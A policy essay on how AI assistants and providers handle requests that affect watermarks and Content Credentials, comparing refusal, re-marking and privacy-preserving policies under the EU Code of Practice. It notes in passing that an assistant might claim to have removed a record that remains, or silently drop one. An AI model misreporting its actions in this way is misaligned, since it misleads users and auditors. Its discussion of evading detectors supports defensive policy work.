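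Digital Camera World describes a conversation in which a user asked Gemini to remove "all marks and text over the image". Those words could refer to a photographer's name, a caption or a visible AI logo. A model that refuses every request containing the word "watermark" would miss this one, and would wrongly refuse someone who wanted to remove the logo that Google now lets users turn off. The model has to check the image to tell what kind of mark it contains.

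In August 2026, a journalist writing for City AM asked Claude whether companies should watermark AI content, for the article *Even Claude says AI watermarking is no ‘silver bullet’*. Claude supported watermarks as one part of a wider system. It said they worked better for images and video than for text, and for text it put more weight on disclosure by whoever publishes the material. It added that the people most likely to misuse AI content have the strongest motive to remove its marks.

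Claude also discussed the weaknesses of watermarks as openly as Anthropic's help page does. But a single conversation about policy is poor evidence of what Claude would do with a file. A model can express support for watermarking and still lose a Content Credential during a routine file conversion because it doesn't connect that task with its stated position.

Neither case tests the requests that matter most here, which are deleting an AI record, rewording text to avoid detection and writing a script that strips marks. A fair test would also have to check the files and text the model produces, because its reply can be misleading. A model might claim to have removed a record that is still there, or refuse to remove one and then drop it without comment when the user asks for a different file format.

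Claude's willingness to reword watermarked text matters less than it first appears, because the new version normally carries Claude's own watermark. The output of a removal script doesn't pass through Claude and gets no new watermark from it, so the most important test is how a model responds when asked to write such a script.

### Humanizers

Some companies sell "humanizers", software that rewrites chatbot text so that it reads as though a person wrote it. Customers may only want to remove stock phrases, or they may want to get past a detector, and the same software can serve both purposes.

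If the humanizer runs on another company's model, that company's policy applies to it. A service that used OpenAI's models and promised students undetectable essays would probably break OpenAI's ban on academic dishonesty. The same service, sold to a marketing department that wanted livelier newsletters, probably breaks no rule, though the advertising may be the only difference. Anthropic's ban on circumventing the terms of other services could also apply to a humanizer that helped customers evade a university's checks, but it is doubtful that a detector that only guesses from style counts as a "guardrail".

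Customers may also be buying less than they think. A humanizer that runs on a current Claude model can get an essay past a style-based detector by making it sound less like a chatbot, while also adding a new Claude watermark. Anthropic's text detector is still in private preview, but educational organisations can apply to use it, as can the media, fact-checkers and regulators. A student who used such a humanizer could therefore pass a style-based check and still be caught if her university starts using Anthropic's detector.

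This is less likely for now with a humanizer built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published in October 2026, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company is introducing it in phases and giving researchers access to detection first.

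## Which requests should a generator accept, and on what terms?

Company rules rarely mention marks, so a provider that wants its assistant to handle these requests consistently has to work out a policy. There are five main options:

- Comply with everything. The assistant does whatever the user asks, and leaves its own mark off the result if the user prefers.
- Refuse anything that weakens a mark, whatever the user's reason.
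- Refuse only when the user says that the aim is to deceive someone.
- Accept edits, but re-mark every output.
- Remove personal data on request, but keep the statement that AI was involved.

Applied literally, the policies would treat eight requests as follows.

| Request | Comply with everything | Refuse what weakens a mark | Refuse stated deception | Edit and re-mark | Keep AI origin, remove personal data |
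|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the grammar in a text | Does it | Refuses, as the text may have a watermark | Does it | Does it, but the new mark may be too faint to detect | Does it |
| Translate a text | Does it | Refuses | Does it | Does it, with a new watermark | Does it, as plain text has no AI field to keep |
| Delete the location from a photo | Does it | Does it if the AI record survives | Does it | Does it and adds a mark | Does it and keeps any AI record |
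| Delete an AI credential to avoid a platform's label | Does it | Refuses | Refuses | Deletes it, then adds a new one | Refuses |
| Reword an essay to pass a detector | Does it | Refuses | Refuses if the user admits to cheating | Does it, with a new watermark | Does it, as there is no AI field to keep |
| Build a web pipeline that drops metadata to save space | Builds it | Refuses | Builds it | Builds it, but can't mark the files it later processes | Builds one that keeps the AI record |
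| Run an authorised test of a watermark's robustness | Helps | Refuses | Helps | Helps, but a new mark may spoil the test | Refuses, unless the policy has a research exception |
| Remove a photographer's ownership mark | Does it | Not covered, as this isn't an AI mark | Refuses only if the user admits to deception | Does it and adds an AI mark | Might do it, as a name is personal data |

None of the five deals properly with the request to remove the photographer's mark. That request needs a separate copyright rule, whatever the provider decides about marks of AI origin.

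### Leaving it to the user

The best reason for accepting every request is that users often know things about a work that no mark can record. In *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (2026), Germani and Spitale, ethicists at the University of Zurich, argue that watermarks suit bulk automated content such as spam, but misdescribe works that a person and an AI system made together. Suppose an artist tries out ideas with an image generator, prints one of the images and paints over it by hand. If the watermark survives, a checker may attribute the whole painting to AI, and if it doesn't, nobody can see that AI played a part. The artist could describe the process accurately, so perhaps she should decide whether her picture needs a mark.

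Germani and Spitale propose that authors explain how they used AI. This works better if the marks are still there. One of their examples is *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian author Andrea Colamedici published under an invented name and wrote partly with ChatGPT and Claude. Nearly all the critics missed the AI's contribution. A watermark could have prompted someone to ask Colamedici about it, though it couldn't have shown how he combined the passages. If assistants removed marks for anyone who asked, readers would depend entirely on each author's willingness to explain.

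Germani and Spitale also warn that people may start to assume unmarked content is real. A free removal service inside every popular chatbot would let anyone exploit that assumption, and this is the strongest objection to the policy. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice can't adopt the policy for files, because they have promised to keep the metadata marks they recognise.

### Refusing whatever weakens a mark

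A blanket refusal spares the provider from judging anyone's motives, and users can't get around it by inventing a better reason.

Some evidence suggests that rules without exceptions are easier to enforce. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) compares a complete ban on AI for academic peer reviewers with a rule that lets them use it to polish their own text. The researchers ran the reviews through software that disguises an AI style, then tested style-based detectors on them. Pangram, a commercial detector, still classed 92.8% of the AI-written reviews as wholly or partly AI, which would help to enforce a complete ban. GPTZero, another commercial detector, caught 86.7% of them, but it also flagged 65.6% of the reviews that people had written and AI had only polished, so a conference that allowed polishing couldn't fairly rely on it.

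But a reviewer can obey a complete ban and still write a review, whereas an assistant that refuses to reword or translate anything can't do a large part of its job. It usually can't tell whether pasted text has a watermark, so it would have to refuse requests just because the text might have one.

*AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 bills and laws from the United States and the EU, from 2022 to early 2025. Seven banned anyone from removing a disclosure of AI use. The paper warns that such bans could make criminals of people who compress an image and of researchers who remove watermarks to improve them. An assistant's refusal is much milder than prosecution, but a blanket rule of refusing would turn away the same people. It would even undermine its own purpose, because developers need robustness tests to find weak watermarks.

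### Judging by the stated aim

A rule against stated deception avoids these problems because it targets the deception itself and doesn't restrict the translator or the web developer. It has few precedents in the bills that Fábrega and colleagues studied. By their count, only one of the seven removal bans, from Ohio, was limited to people who act "with the purpose of concealing" that AI made the content. The COPIED Act's condition about deceptive commercial practices comes close to this limit.

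Users can get around this rule by not stating their aim. Someone who is refused after asking to delete a credential "so TikTok won't label this" can ask again without those words and get the file. The rule therefore mostly catches people who are candid or inexperienced. Fábrega and colleagues think it is hard to distinguish accidental from adversarial removal even when the law makes purpose the test, and a court has far more time and evidence than a chatbot does.

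A provider could train a filter to predict the aims that users leave out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant receives 1,000 requests to reword text, 50 of them deceptive. The filter catches 80% of the deceptive requests and wrongly refuses 5% of the other 950. It turns away 40 deceivers and about 48 honest users, so more than half of the people it refuses are honest.

The result depends heavily on how common deception is, which nobody knows.

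| Deceptive requests per 1,000 (invented) | Deceivers refused | Honest users refused | Honest share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | about 50 | 86% |
| 50 | 40 | about 48 | 54% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% |

Whether the filter in the middle row is worth using depends on the stakes. An honest user who is refused may lose a few minutes, while a successful deception can do much more harm. Many people would accept 48 wrongful refusals if the filter prevented 40 deceptions. But a refused deceiver can rephrase the request or use another tool. If half of them succeed that way, the filter prevents only 20 deceptions and still refuses 48 honest users. Some of those users, such as a person who needs simpler sentences because of a disability, will also lose more than a few minutes.

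A provider that refuses people who say they want to deceive will rarely turn away an honest user. If a student writes that her course bans AI and that she needs the essay to look like her own work, the provider doesn't have to guess her intent and can sensibly refuse. It needs some other rule for people who don't explain their requests.

### What re-marking achieves

Re-marking lets the assistant accept a request without knowing the reason for it. Suppose a user asks Claude to reword an article that Gemini wrote. The rewrite may destroy Google's watermark, but Anthropic's key influences the choice of the new words, so Anthropic's detector may find a mark where Google's no longer can. The user gets a livelier article if that was the goal, but gains little if the goal was to hide the AI involvement.

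Anthropic already watermarks all the text its supported models write, whether or not Claude recognises a request as suspicious.

Honest users lose little quality from watermarking. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model generated one watermarked answer and two ordinary ones for each of 500 open-ended prompts. The watermarked prose differed from the ordinary prose no more than the two ordinary answers differed from each other.

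The same experiment indicates roughly how often a detector would find a new mark. With the cut-off set so that the detector would wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, it found the watermark in 39% of 200-token passages and in 56% to 59% of 400-token passages.

Suppose the assistant in the invented example had accepted all 1,000 requests and re-marked the results. At these rates, about 20 of the 50 deceptive texts would have a detectable mark if they were 200 tokens long, and 28 to 30 if they were 400. That is fewer than the 40 deceivers the filter turned away, but re-marking refuses no honest users, and nobody gains by hiding their purpose. Someone with access to the detector has to check the text, however. The rates for commercial systems could be quite different, because the researchers used small models and a simple scoring method.

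The mark would be just as detectable in the honest texts. At 400 tokens, more than 500 of the 950 honest users would have text that a detector could link to AI.

### Where re-marking fails

A new mark appears only if the last model to rewrite the text adds one. For example, someone can ask Claude for an essay and then reword it with an open-weight model that adds no watermark.

WITNESS wanted the Code of Practice to require developers of open-weight models to build marking into the model during training. People who adapted a model would preserve the marking where they could, and sites that distribute models would check that it was still there. WITNESS conceded that determined users could still weaken the marking, but argued that "imperfect friction is still friction". The final Code only encourages developers to put watermarks in their models, so re-marking will mostly affect people who stay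 with commercial systems. That may still be most people, since they have no reason to run their own model.

Re-marking also replaces information about where a text came from. After Claude rewords the Gemini article, a detector may link the text to Anthropic but no longer to Google. An investigator tracing a disinformation campaign might then ask the wrong company for records. Nemecek and colleagues say that how to check text that has passed through several companies' models is an open question, because each company has its own key and they share no detector. The Code may make such checks easier. Its signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection systems work together, according to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which reproduces IPTC's commentary. Fact-checkers could then send one query instead of trying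 each company's detector.

The most serious objection concerns people who wrote the original text, such as the student whose essay gains a watermark when Claude rewords it. The mark is accurate, but a teacher may read it as evidence that the student wrote nothing. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies can measure how often detectors flag human writing that AI has edited. They add that a person who disputes a result can challenge it only through the tools of the company that produced the result.

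*Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026), a technical paper on a newer method, similarly describes detection in its ethics statement as "statistical evidence, not conclusive proof of authorship or misconduct". It also says that anyone who deploys a watermark should account for mixed authorship and false attribution.

Two measures would reduce this harm. Detectors could report what proportion of a text a system generated, which the Code allows, although this may be hard to measure reliably. A provider could also have its assistant warn users before a substantial rewrite that the result will carry a mark. The student could then ask for comments on her essay instead and make the changes herself.

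The same harm can happen to genuine photographs, for instance if an assistant deletes the location from a picture of a protest and adds a watermark to the image. Under the European Commission's guidelines, compression, format conversion and even blurring faces count as standard editing, which needs no mark. The assistant should therefore change only the metadata. A rule that every output must be re-marked is too broad, because it would cover edits that add no AI content.

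Adding a new AI mark also doesn't make a harmful request harmless. When Google's experimental Gemini model replaced ownership marks with its own small diamond, viewers could tell that AI was involved, but the photographers had still lost their marks.

### Removing personal data and keeping the AI record

Much of the tension between privacy and transparency disappears if the assistant treats data about people and data about tools as separate parts of a file. WITNESS proposed this division for the Code, with data about tools kept and data about people left out by default. WITNESS also wanted each company to add its own mark to the existing chain, so its proposal combines this policy with re-marking.

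The European Commission's guidelines make a similar distinction. The EU's marking duty focuses on how content is made, "not on who created the content", so providers shouldn't process information about the creator in order to mark it. The Code encourages companies to keep sensitive details separate from the AI statement. IPTC takes this to mean that publishers should put richer metadata in separate assertions within a C2PA record, using a format from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG).

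An assistant that follows this policy can freely delete a location, a name or an email address. It refuses only one metadata request outright, which is to delete an AI credential to avoid a platform's label. That user has no personal data to protect and wants to hide the AI's involvement from the platform's audience.

The policy needs two qualifications. First, a photographer's name is personal data, so a careless assistant might delete it for a stranger who wants to steal the picture. WITNESS's wording doesn't fully rule this out. It leaves control over such data with rights-holders and whoever is legally responsible for it, but it also lets a company delete personal information it decides the record doesn't need. An assistant can't easily verify who is asking, but it can treat a name in a copyright field differently from a name in an account field. Second, if the AI statement itself is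 false, the assistant should correct or delete it.

Plain text is a harder problem because the policy doesn't help with it. A paragraph that a user pastes in for rewording has no AI field to keep or personal field to remove.

### Why files and text need different rules

In a file, the statement that AI was involved is separate from the content, so an assistant can crop, brighten or shrink a picture and still write that statement into the new file. Including it doesn't change how the picture looks, so the user loses only the ability to hide the AI's part in it.

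The request for a web pipeline shows how little a user's goal usually conflicts with keeping the AI record. A developer who drops metadata to make pages load faster mainly wants to save space, and much of a large record may be preview images and similar data. The assistant can write a pipeline that discards the preview and keeps a short AI record. This takes some extra work, because the developer has to set up signing and every resized picture needs a new signature. Alternatively, the pipeline can link to a copy of the full record stored elsewhere. The website's visitors wouldn't notice the difference, and the developer would still get smaller files.

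If the developer insists on dropping everything, the assistant has less reason to refuse than it would with a script that only removes AI records, because the pipeline is useful even when no picture has such a record. The assistant can explain what would be lost and write the pipeline as asked. It should refuse to write the removal script, because the provider can't re-mark the files that the script processes.

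A watermark in text consists of the pattern of words, so an assistant can't reword the text and preserve the old mark. Its only options are to refuse the request or to put a new mark on the result.

When a provider re-marks a file, the new Content Credential can point to the earlier one, so a picture that has passed through three systems can carry a record of all three. A new text watermark usually replaces the old one. But re-marking a file without keeping its history can make the record less accurate. If OpenAI's record shows that AI made a whole picture, and another assistant replaces that record with one that mentions only a brightness adjustment, viewers will think a person made the picture and AI touched it up. A provider that re-marks a file therefore has to keep the old record and add its own.

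For plain text, the draft of the Code that WITNESS commented on encouraged providers to offer a signed certificate with a copy of the text, which users could download and pass on. The final clause on metadata omits this. A certificate would have helped authors show exactly which words came from the AI, but a dishonest author could have withheld it.

Documents such as PDFs have both kinds of mark. An assistant that rewrites a marked report should keep the AI record in the file and watermark the new text. Nemecek and colleagues warn that later edits can make the two marks contradict each other. For instance, a person might replace most of the AI's sentences, so that the file still has a valid record of AI use but no detector finds a watermark in the text. The record would still be accurate about the document's history, so a checking tool should report both results and not treat the missing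 watermark as a sign of forgery.

The best policy is therefore to keep the AI statement in files but remove personal data on request, and to accept edits to text but watermark the result and tell the user about the watermark. In either case, the assistant can refuse people who openly say they want to deceive someone, since few honest users would be refused. Under this policy, the assistant accepts nearly all of the ordinary work in the table and declines to delete an AI credential. If a student wants her text to pass a detector, the assistant edits it and adds a new watermark, unless she says she is cheating, in which case it refuses.

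Authorised testing needs an exception to these rules. The Code already makes one for research and security audits, and WITNESS's version allowed removal to benchmark a marking system's security. Some tests also require a generator that adds no watermark. A researcher can use Claude to test whether Google's watermark survives a rewrite, because Google's detector doesn't detect the mark that Claude adds. But to test whether Anthropic's own watermark survives, Anthropic would have to give her a version of Claude that adds no watermark, because otherwise the rewrite would carry a new mark that looks the same as the old one.

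## How could such a policy be enforced?

A provider can enforce most of this policy with its own software, because it controls what its systems produce. It has much less influence over pictures that users have downloaded or removal tools that other people have published. For those, it relies on websites, platforms and regulators, who usually can't tell whether anyone has removed a mark.

### Inside the provider's own systems

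A model can refuse to delete an AI credential, or to write a script whose only use is stripping marks. But it can refuse only what it recognises. Users don't have to say what they are trying to do, and an agent asked only to resize a picture can lose the credential in the process. A model may also respond differently to the same request, so a provider shouldn't rely on refusals for anything that ordinary software could do.

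Ordinary software can carry metadata from input to output, updating the old record and signing the result whatever the model writes in the conversation. The Code of Practice states that the duty to carry metadata forward doesn't make a signatory responsible for other companies' marks, which removes one reason to drop them.

This software can't help with files it never handles. For example, a coding agent on a user's own computer may convert a folder of pictures with whatever program is installed there. The provider would have to give the agent a tool that preserves AI records and instruct the agent to use it.

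Re-marking is the most dependable control for text, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Anthropic applies its watermark at the model level, so the watermark is present whichever product the text comes from. Content Credentials, which are signed records, cover less because Claude attaches one only when it creates a file. A developer who turns plain text from Claude into a document gets the watermark but no credential, and has to add one separately.

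Contract terms let a provider suspend an account after it learns that the user has broken the rules. The provider can see when a user repeatedly asks the assistant to remove AI marks from files, but not when someone removes them with another program at home. Terms are more effective against business customers, because a company-wide account is harder to replace than a hobbyist's.

### Hosts, stores and platforms

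Fábrega and colleagues report that people can trivially remove every existing watermark for open-weight models, and that nobody knows whether a better one is possible. The websites that distribute these models are therefore an important place to enforce the policy. A host can withdraw a model whose description advertises that its marking is disabled, and California will require this from January 2027. But the host can't recall copies already downloaded, and it may not notice an altered model if the uploader doesn't disclose the change.

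App stores and code repositories can refuse to host removal tools. A store that reviews apps before listing them can reject any that promise to erase AI marks. A repository usually acts after publication, which may be too late. Guillaume Meyer's free tool was copied thousands of times within days, so deleting the original would have achieved little.

Two signatories of the Code run such services. Google has an app store, and Microsoft owns GitHub, where Meyer's project appeared. The Code forbids signatories to "make available on the market" tools whose purpose is circumvention. It is unclear whether hosting a stranger's free code counts. The clause appears among commitments about the signatories' own generators, which suggests that hosting doesn't count.

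A strict takedown rule would also catch code that researchers publish to test watermarks. Fábrega and colleagues compare bans on removing watermarks to overbroad computer crime laws, which have discouraged research that would have made the internet safer. A repository could treat a test suite differently from a product advertised to students, though the same program might serve both purposes.

Platforms can do little about a file that a user stripped before uploading, and their duties in Europe are limited. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that, under the draft guidelines, companies that only host or pass on other people's AI content generally aren't deployers. The largest platforms have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Code encourages signatories to make their detectors available within platforms, which would help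 find watermarks in files that have lost their metadata.

Regulators can compel companies to cooperate. If an authority gives reasons for its request, a signatory has to hand over its compliance documents and give access to its marks and detectors. These requirements don't apply to a private person who removes the marks from a file at home.

### The detector dilemma

Susser and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a public detector also helps people test whether they have succeeded in removing a mark. This mainly concerns watermarks. It hardly affects Content Credentials, because anyone can already see whether a file has them.

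Anyone can use Anthropic's free Claude Content Checker to look for a credential in a file, but the company's text watermark detector is still in private preview. The preview is also open to selected businesses that must check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access but gives no date.

The Code allows this restriction because text detectors may give misleading results, not because they might help people remove marks. Signatories therefore have to lift it once more reliable text detectors become the state of the art. Those detectors will then be available both to readers and to people who want to check that they have removed a watermark.

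Under the Code, providers must offer detection for free, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests. Journalists, researchers, regulators and civil society groups never have to pay.

Rate limits, which cap how many checks one user can run, make it harder to use a detector to test whether marks have been removed. The Code encourages them, but its privacy rules require the operator to delete submitted content immediately after checking it and keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs. The operator might see that one account ran 300 checks, but it couldn't keep the texts to find out whether they were 300 versions of the same essay. The privacy rules are still reasonable, since people will submit confidential documents and other people's unpublished work.

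Restricted access makes it harder for people to dispute a result. A student whose university finds a Claude watermark in her essay can't run Anthropic's detector herself, because the preview is for organisations. The Code offers a partial remedy by letting users of a detector download a digitally signed result that includes the time and a hash of the content. If the university gave her this file, she could check whether the university had tested the essay she submitted and not an altered copy.

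She would still have to trust whoever runs the detector. Fábrega and colleagues note that the operator of a detection service could return incorrect answers, and ask whether anyone would be able to tell. None of the policy documents they studied discusses whom the public has to rely on for this infrastructure.

### The February 2027 deadline

By 2 February 2027, signatories of the Code must adopt at least one way of making their watermark detectors work together:

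- A standard access method that sends a query to the relevant company's detector and returns a result that other checking tools can interpret.
- A publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use.
- A shared detector, run by a group of signatories that any other signatory can join.
- Another solution that works comparably well.

A shared detector would increase the risk of misuse, because someone with access could test an altered text against several companies' watermarks at once. A signpost reveals less, because it identifies the detector without providing the result, but it is useless once an edit has destroyed it. The Code requires safeguards against misuse and requires that the solution not make other watermarks less robust.

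### What a missing mark proves

Even a perfect detector can't show why a mark is missing. Suppose, using invented rates, that 50 of 500 AI-made pictures never had a mark. Users deliberately strip the marks from 45 of the other 450 before posting them, and platforms then lose the marks on 60% of the remaining 405, which is 243 pictures. Of the 338 pictures now unmarked, users deliberately stripped only 45, or 13%. An authority that treated every unmarked picture as deliberately stripped would be wrong 87% of the time.

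Proof that someone removed a mark wouldn't show who did it. A picture may pass from its creator to a colleague, an agency and a newspaper, and any of them could have removed the mark or used software that lost it.

The presence of a mark isn't conclusive either. According to Fábrega and colleagues, people can forge the vast majority of current marks. A company's watermark on an offensive picture therefore doesn't prove that the company's system made the picture.

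Provider logs could settle some of these questions. If OpenAI had a record of generating a marked picture on 3 November, an unmarked copy found in December must have lost its mark in between. The log still wouldn't show who removed the mark, because the user might have sent the marked file to someone else.

A full log of an assistant's output would seriously threaten privacy because it would include medical letters, legal drafts and journalists' unpublished work. The Code therefore limits optional logging to the system's output and creates no general commitment to keep prompts. It also gives users control over what the provider logs and how long it keeps the data. Someone who plans to strip a mark could presumably use that control to keep the output out of the log, which would make the log least useful in the most important cases.

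Storing fingerprints without account details is a better compromise than keeping a permanent archive of everyone's conversations. The fingerprints would let a provider confirm that its system made a picture without revealing who asked for it. They wouldn't identify the person who stripped the mark, but identifying that person doesn't justify keeping such an archive.

The Code also allows forensic detectors, which look for signs of a company's own AI output after someone has stripped the marks. It says this technology wasn't mature enough to meet the law's requirements when the Code came out.

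### How an auditor could test a provider

An auditor can avoid the problem of proof by testing the provider's system with content whose marks are already known. The Code requires signatories to test how reliable and robust their marks are, but not how their assistants respond to requests that affect marks. No regulator or standards body appears to have adopted such a test, so the design below is a proposal.

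The auditor would collect marked files and texts from several generators, along with genuine photographs and human writing for comparison. For each item, the auditor would write matched requests that differ only in the stated reason. One might ask to shrink a picture for a website, another might ask to shrink it to sell as a real photograph, and a third would give no reason. Some requests should ask directly to remove a record, including a few with a good reason, such as correcting a false record.

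The auditor would send these requests through the app, the programming interface and any agents, because each may handle files differently. It should use ordinary accounts so that the provider can't give the test traffic special treatment. With 200 requests in each group, a measured refusal rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

The auditor would then measure the share of returned files that still have a valid AI record or have gained an accurate new one. For returned texts, the auditor would measure how often a detector finds a watermark and compare that with the rate for fresh text of the same length from the same model. Without that comparison, the auditor might blame the editing for a weakness of the watermark itself.

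Results for three invented providers show why the auditor needs all three measures:

| Provider | Innocent requests refused | Deceptive requests refused | Marks kept or replaced after edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 90% | 40% |
| B | 45% | 92% | 95% |
| C | 3% | 30% | 97% |

Provider A loses the most marks, though it looks best to someone who reads only the conversations. Suppose each company receives 1,000 requests to edit marked content, 50 of them deceptive. Provider A accepts only five of the deceptive requests but loses the marks on three of those items. Provider C accepts 35 and loses the mark on about one. Provider A also returns about 560 innocent users' items without a mark, compared with 28 from Provider C. Provider B rarely loses marks, but it turns away more than 400 innocent users.

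Provider C should still refuse more of the people who admit they want to deceive someone, since they could take its marked output to another tool. An auditor should publish the three figures separately, because a combined score could hide a serious failure.

Outside auditors may need permission to test AI systems, since OpenAI's policies forbid unsolicited safety testing. The Code gives them some support by guaranteeing independent researchers free access to detectors. It also requires signatories to correct substantiated shortcomings that third parties report, so a published audit could lead to changes before any regulator acts.

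### Mandates that assume too much

A regulator can't enforce a rule that no technology can satisfy. In a June 2026 paper, Fábrega and colleagues found that lawmakers often write such rules. Of the 43 bills and laws they studied, 14 required providers to mark their output, and all 14 set broad requirements for everything a model produces. But an answer as short as a single vowel leaves almost no room for a watermark. Researchers instead define watermarking schemes that add a mark only under certain conditions.

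Only two of the 14 documents that required hidden marks mentioned how anyone would detect them. A watermark that nobody could find would satisfy the other 12, read literally. Some also required details such as the time of creation, although a text watermark can typically hold only a few bits of information.

Ten documents contained only general requests for marks that are hard to remove. They don't indicate whether an image watermark that survives cropping but not compression is better than one that survives compression but not cropping. Six required marks to be as robust as technically feasible, which, taken literally, would favour a visible mark that covers the entire picture.

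Thirty-six of the 43 documents were failed bills. The EU's Code, published later, avoids several of these mistakes by exempting very short text, requiring detectors and listing the kinds of edits marks should withstand.

But the Code doesn't set a minimum detection rate. Garina notes that companies will at first rely on their own tests, because common benchmarks don't yet exist. If one company's watermark survives paraphrasing 40% of the time and another's 80%, both companies could claim to have done what was feasible. An authority would struggle to prove the first company wrong without an agreed test.

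### EU enforcement so far

No investigation or fine over missing or stripped marks appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is unsurprising, since generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

The European Commission's AI Office can carry out inspections, accept binding commitments and impose fines and recurring penalty payments, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. The Office supervises companies that build both a model and the system based on it, as well as AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. It can therefore examine both the marks on a chatbot's output and the AI features of a platform such as YouTube.

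The procedural rules, still a draft in October, would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step could each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Old evidence may therefore matter. The Code helps by requiring a signatory that replaces its detector to ensure that the new one recognises older marks.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They concerned the separate duties of companies that make general-purpose models. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

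The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three civil society organisations argued that the most demanding duties for AI companies rest on the companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The letter was about the safety of the most advanced models, but the same criticism applies to marks, which companies also test themselves.

National authorities started slowly. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026, only eight EU member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

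The easiest first case would be against a company whose generator adds no marks. An authority could generate 100 pictures itself and check them immediately, which would leave no doubt about who had failed to mark them. Researchers found no machine-readable mark in two of the 17 files they made in September, so such a case may not be hard to find.

A case against an assistant that strips credentials would require comparing files before and after editing. It would also have a weaker legal basis, because the promise to preserve existing metadata binds only the Code's signatories.
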